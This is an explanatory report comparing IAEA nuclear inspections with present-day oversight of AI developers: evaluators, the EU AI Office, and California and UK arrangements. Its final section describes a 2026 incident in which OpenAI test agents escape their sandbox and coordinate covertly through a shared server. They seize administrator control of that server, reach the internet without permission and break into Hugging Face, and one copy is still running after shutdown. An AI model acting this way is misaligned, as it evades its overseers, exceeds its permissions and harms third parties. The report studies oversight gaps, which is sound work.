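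The agency does this work with a few hundred inspectors and, in recent years, about €150 million a year from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions. In 2025 inspectors made nearly 3,000 visits to more than 1,400 sites. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. In 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, or about 11 days per site on average, though large plutonium plants take far more and small research sites far less.

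The number of inspections has not kept up with the industry. Inspectors made 3,011 verification visits in 2018, slightly more than in 2025, when they had about a hundred more sites to cover. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (2026) that the department's situation was more complex and financially strained than ever.

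## What happens after nuclear inspectors find a violation?

Inspectors who find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement cannot fine it, seize its uranium or close its plants. They can only report what they found, and the report goes through several stages before it reaches anyone with the power to punish.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member states, calls on the offender to fix the violation immediately and must report the case to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Formally, neither the inspectors, the Director General nor the Board can block a case.

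In practice, almost everyone involved can slow the process. The agency's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, according to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016). In 2003 the United States wanted the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to use the term about Iran because it expected this to send the case to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it, and he wrote of "breaches" instead.

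The Board decides by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. But it prefers consensus, and safeguards agreements require it to give the accused state every reasonable chance to explain itself, so reluctant members can often win another round of inspections. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the safeguards department, points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Board also has no deadline for reporting violations to the Security Council, and he thinks it has been inconsistent. In 2004 it reported Libya, which had just given up a secret weapons programme, "for information purposes only". It never reported South Korea or Egypt, though both had failed to declare nuclear experiments. Iran later used such inconsistencies to argue that its own referral was improper.

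The Board's own penalties are light. It can cut off technical help and ask for the return of equipment. The agency's General Conference can also suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. A government that wants a bomb badly enough to cheat would probably accept all of these penalties.

The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it, including to protect a friendly state. These are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. If the Council does nothing, individual governments can still negotiate with the offender, impose their own sanctions or attack it, and the agency has no say in which they choose.

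### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1989, and had about 90 grams. Inspectors checked this by taking samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, which chemists remove whenever they separate plutonium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said had come from it. North Korea had evidently left some plutonium out of its declaration, and nobody outside the country knew whether it was grams or kilograms.

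The answer probably lay in two waste sites that North Korea had not declared. American satellites had photographed workers disguising one of them, and the United States gave the agency the pictures. In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites, the first such request for an undeclared location. North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

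Monitoring worked well in North Korea. Inspectors caught its false declaration within months, and American intelligence then told them where to look. China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only asked North Korea to comply. The United States negotiated with North Korea, which in June suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it would have taken effect.

Before the bargain of October 1994, North Korea had pulled about 8,000 used fuel rods out of its reactor in a way that destroyed the record of the reactor's past operation, and Washington had considered bombing Yongbyon. Under the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors watched the freeze for eight years but never got to the waste sites. In October 2002, based on intelligence, American officials accused North Korea of secretly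 working on uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council a second time, but the Council took no action. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned the next year, but North Korea expelled them permanently in 2009.

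### Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria had not declared the building and no inspector had ever been there, but Israel had found it through its own intelligence. The United States also knew about it but did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, when Washington released photographs of what it called a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. ElBaradei objected to the bombing and the delay, because inspectors could have examined the building while it still stood.

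Syria allowed inspectors one visit to the bombed site, in June 2008. By then it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, and Syria refused further visits. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the finding, and the Council took no action. Inspectors could not take samples at related sites until 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. The new government agreed to further access in June 2025.

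Safeguards missed Syria's reactor completely. Israel, acting alone, bombed it before anyone had told the IAEA about it, and the strike kept Syria from getting plutonium. Israel had reason to hurry, because bombing a reactor after it has started up can scatter radioactive material. Syria might also have turned inspectors away, as North Korea had. But then the reactor would still have been standing as evidence for the whole Board, whereas the air strike led to four years of argument about particles in the soil.

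### Iran before 2025

The Iranian case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Inspectors visited early the next year, and by November ElBaradei had described almost two decades of concealed work. The Board still did not report Iran to the Security Council. As Goldschmidt recounts, Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and the Board wanted to give that agreement a chance.

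The understanding broke down in 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, starting that December, imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had belatedly mentioned the plant to the agency days before, but intelligence services had again found it first.

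The most effective response was the deal of July 2015. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and in return other countries lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors gained more access than the Additional Protocol gives them. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to break them in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

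Meanwhile the agency was investigating Iran's earlier nuclear work. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had stolen an archive on Iran's past weapons work. Inspectors took samples at several undeclared sites and found uranium particles, which Iran never explained to their satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The Board had "deliberated for years" before doing so, according to the UK government (2026), and even then it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

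### The strikes, and what inspectors can see now

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency's report of 13 November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. The agency stopped verification when the attack began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June because of the danger. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran.

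A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear sites were hit. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. Director General Rafael Grossi reported at the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The most worrying gap is in monitoring Iran's highly enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the bombing started. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further for a weapon. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the 60% enriched uranium remains at one site. It aims to detect diversion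 of such material within a month, but it has not been able to check this stock for seventeen months.

Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has not accused Iran of diverting anything, but it wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

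On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It had deferred the referral three times since the June 2025 finding, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Council probably learned little from the referral, because the Director General was already sending it his reports on Iran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto any new measure.

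Russia and China had already lost one fight over sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, and the sanctions came back that September. Russia and China do not accept that they are back in force, and the Western powers have found no way to make anyone enforce them. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that on 17 September 2026, eight days after the referral, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, which 11 of the Council's 15 members had supported.

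Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider settlement. Its ambassador to the agency told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi has repeatedly found no technical obstacle. He has proposed a gradual return of inspectors, which looks more promising than waiting for the Security Council.

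### Has the agency failed?

Critics who say the system has failed can point first to North Korea, which now has dozens of warheads despite two referrals. Iran enriched uranium to within a short step of weapons grade while inspectors measured its progress. Critics can also argue that the Board has become less united. Findlay found that support for findings of non-compliance had fallen steadily, partly because Western and non-aligned states were split and partly because the evidence had become harder to judge. The votes on the three countries follow this pattern, apart from a small recovery in 2025.

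| Finding of non-compliance | Votes for, against and abstaining | UN sanctions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | After 13 years, when it tested a bomb |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | After 15 months |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | None over its nuclear work |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Old sanctions restored after three months, under the 2015 deal |

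Most of this is evidence against the Security Council. Wasil (2024) observes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency has no authority to intervene, so enforcement depends on what governments want, especially the great powers. Thomas and White likewise blame the June 2025 war on the UN and the wider international order. This defence of the agency is fair on enforcement but too lenient on detection. Exiles or intelligence services were first to find the Syrian reactor and Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors made the first discovery only in North Korea, while checking a declaration.

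The agency's defenders argue that it has deterred some states and delayed others. Only one country, North Korea, has joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and then built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. But inspections are only one possible reason the number is so low. American security guarantees persuaded several allies that they didn't need a bomb, and many countries never wanted one.

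Iran offers a closer test. The agency and Western governments believe that it ran an organised bomb programme until 2003 (Newsday, 2025). Inspectors began examining the sites that the exiles had named that same year, which suggests that exposure mattered. But American troops had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq, and no one outside Iran's leadership can say whether the exposure or the invasion frightened it more.

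The evidence of delay is stronger because it is easier to see what the delay prevented. When North Korea froze its plants in 1994, it was building two larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and it never finished them. The 2015 deal kept Iran's stockpile small until after the United States left the deal. In both cases, governments first reached an agreement with the suspected state, and inspectors then gave each side reason to believe the other was keeping it. Inspectors had little effect on the programmes where there was no agreement to verify.

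The agency can also report that a danger is absent, though governments tend to overlook this when they judge its record. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain, whose intelligence services disagreed, invaded within two weeks and found no such programme. Cases like this are a good reason to have an agency that neither side controls, even if intelligence services usually find hidden plants first.

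That kind of trust will be harder to win after the bombing of Iran. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, argues that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, and Iran's obligation to admit inspectors does not depend on what he says. But other governments will have noticed that Natanz and Fordow were under safeguards when they were bombed. A government with a half-built enrichment plant may now see less advantage in declaring it.

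## Who watches powerful AI developers today, and under what authority?

The companies that build the most capable AI monitor themselves and choose most of the outsiders who check on them. The main exception is the European Union, which has had the power since August 2026 to make a developer open its models for testing. No inspector with the IAEA's rights visits these companies.

### The developers themselves

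A developer can observe its own models more closely than anyone else can. It stores transcripts of its agents' actions and, for many models, a chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Agents produce far more text than staff can read, so developers use other AI models to scan the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to examine. A developer can also test a model during training, when few outsiders know it exists, and it can switch off any copy on its own machines.

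In the United States, monitoring of powerful AI developers rests mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

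Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives their findings and makes sure the problems are fixed. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies have not agreed on a testing method. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. Both deadlines are voluntary commitments, so a company that misses one breaks no law.

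Companies' reports about themselves can also mislead. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", meaning how much the company's AI development had sped up. No outsider could have discovered this without access that Anthropic chose to give.

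### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators, who would report their conclusions.

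Under an arrangement that began in October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the missing text. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and needs the company's approval to publish.

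METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. That makes it more independent than a paid auditor, but it still needs an invitation, and no law requires Anthropic to keep inviting it.

Redactions have already limited public scrutiny of work that METR began before the October arrangement. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but said that the public had to rely on METR's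 judgment more than it considered ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but it means that the most alarming findings will often be the hardest to publish. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Earlier in the year, METR had run a one-month exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

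OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research, the fourth assessor, has sent six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the team's questions, including whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

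The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks and can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models. OpenAI may also redact other confidential information, though Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive an unredacted report.

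Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. It also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noticed a more basic omission, that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but the first phase does not include this.

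### Employees who raise concerns

Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

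The three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, saying they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

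Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders responded that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

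OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and the researchers could have broken a rule in good faith. But an employee who sees a problem now has more reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator. The November agreements add to this. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

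California law bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### Britain and the White House

The British government launched the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. One of its teams tests methods for keeping AI systems under human control, such as having people audit behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. In January 2025 the government said it intended to give the institute a statutory basis, but a year later it had not published an AI safety bill, according to the House of Lords Library. The institute still has access to models before release only through voluntary agreements.

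In September 2026 it emerged that those agreements also depended on the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models. Bloomberg had reported that the Trump administration told them to wait until American authorities judged the models secure. British ministers never confirmed a general block, but the institute wrote that month that Anthropic had not allowed any organisation outside the United States to use its Mythos 5.1 model.

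Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles with making the talks possible. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he is confident about the latest models but thinks a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain regained its access through persuasion and could lose it again.

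The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models by agreement with developers and cannot require them to take part. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If the press reports about the British block are right, American officials can influence who sees a model without a statute giving them that role.

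### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. They must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that the public can also report incidents confidentially. The largest developers must send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover the period before release, when most outsiders have no information about the models.

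But the state does not inspect the developers. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It is therefore debatable whether the July 2026 escape qualified.

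New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. New York's requires reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The Trump administration opposes separate state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### The EU AI Office

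The European Commission's AI Office has the most complete mandate. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

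*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers escalate. The office can first demand documents, such as technical descriptions and test results. If these are not enough, or if the EU's own scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict or withdraw the model. Before the last two steps, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers there legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would be over €9 billion.

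The European Commission says it prefers informal talks with developers and will use its powers when talks are not enough. This may be sensible, since the office needs companies to explain systems that few outsiders understand. Christoph worries that too much patience would lead developers not to take the office seriously. He compares it with the Commission staff who enforce the EU's law on online platforms. They opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the company's duties under that law taking effect. This made other platforms more careful, even though the first year brought no fines.

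That team was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research funding and other policy, and the unit that supervises the most advanced models is small. The research group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph thinks qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer, which is a problem because the AI Office plans to appoint them.

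The office's strongest sanction, taking a model off the market, also applies only in Europe. If a company uses a model only in its own laboratories in California, the law requires the company to report the model, but the office probably could not make the company stop using it.

### The United Nations and China

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and opportunities in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel has no right to visit a company or demand documents, so it depends on what developers and researchers disclose.

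Chinese developers answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The tests focus on a model's output, especially about politics, though the standards also cover other harms. The rules exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China, so they cover even less internal use than the European rules do. The government could presumably still intervene, because it regularly orders online services to shut down and doesn't need an AI law to put pressure on a company. Outsiders have a much harder time learning whether Chinese officials look for signs that a model might escape control. A network of Chinese institutions presented itself in 2025 as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is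 not a regulator.

### Who holds which powers

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Who watches | Authority | What they can see | What they can compel | Staff | Beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Ownership, the White House accord, and EU and state duties | Nearly everything about their own models | Changes to their own models | Unclear | Copies on other people's machines |
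| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's invitation | Most internal systems | Nothing | 6 | Customer data, model architecture, other companies |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Contracts for pilot projects | Selected models, tests and records | Nothing | 6 from Apollo; others unclear | Slack, most employees, compliance with safety rules |
| British AISI | Voluntary agreements | Models the companies provide | Nothing | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Any model a company or Washington withholds |
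| American CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Models the companies provide | Nothing | Unclear | Any model a company withholds |
| California | State law | Reports of incidents and internal risk | Reports; fines through the courts | Unclear | Incidents outside the legal definition |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Documents, models and source code | Access, safety measures, withdrawal, fines | Over 125 in 2025, on all its work | Models not on the EU market |
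| UN panel | General Assembly resolution | Published research | Nothing | 40 members | Everything companies keep private |
| China's internet regulator | 2023 rules and general state power | Public services before launch | Registration, changes, shutdown | Unclear | Internal use under the 2023 rules |

### The tasks that nobody holds

Developers themselves do most of the monitoring. METR can do some of it at Anthropic, as can OpenAI's assessors within their narrow projects. British and American government testers mainly examine models before release and do not track what they do afterwards, while the Californian and European offices rely mostly on the companies' own reports. Nobody is responsible for searching for model copies running on other people's machines or for developers that have declared nothing. Someone who found either could report it in California, whereas the scientists who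 knew about He Jiankui's experiment had no comparable way to report it.

METR, the British institute, the AI Office and MI5's new centre all judge what warning signs mean, but they have no agreed measure to judge by. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about "auditing" loss-of-control risk. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could test, and a model that scores well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned in training how to pass it. IAEA inspectors all used the same number, the significant quantity, though it was open to criticism. Cotra thinks researchers cannot develop such standards for AI while they have to trust judgments based on secret evidence, so each large redaction also slows the science that would make evaluators easier to check.

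Reporting duties are owed mainly to public authorities. Developers must inform the AI Office and, in narrow cases, California. Evaluators can inform the public, with some material redacted, and the UN panel informs governments once a year. None of these arrangements requires a developer whose agent has entered the computers of a hospital or business to warn that organization, which may have only hours to protect itself.

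Stopping is the least covered of the four tasks. A developer can shut down the copies it controls, and European and Chinese authorities can take a product off their own markets. California can go to court after the harm is done. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was only one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of this would stop an agent that had copied itself to a rented server abroad. The developer would have no right to enter the server, and a European recall would not affect the copy. The company renting out the server could turn it off, but might not know the agent was there.

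## When AI agents escaped testing in 2026, who noticed and who responded?

By 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found the agents, stopped the intrusion and called the FBI, but could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible, although its staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May.

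### Early signs at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to training runs in the spring. Agents that should have been working separately had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

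By 4 July the agents were sending so much traffic that the server failed. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's staff and tools had detected the problem three times in six weeks, but the company misjudged what the signs meant. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had already seen it. Lewis Strauss had feared the same failure in American monitoring of foreign bomb tests.

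After a serious alarm, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. The company also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so even if the claim is true, it is little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

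### How the two companies found each other

At Hugging Face, software that uses AI to sift security records flagged the intrusion. Staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Those providers may have included OpenAI, which had switched off such safeguards for its own test. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

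Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and says that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time about agents breaking into its internal network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the theft. OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, and the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately.

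OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion. It credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. That is accurate for the alarm of 19 July, but by that date the intrusion had been over for six days and Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted the company. They could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

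Stopping the models took longer than finding them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July and had reportedly shut down the research model and related models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It needed ten days to be sure it had switched everything off, even though a developer has more control over its own machines than any outsider does.

### Why no law clearly required a report

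California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer must report. New York's law had not yet taken effect in July. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury.
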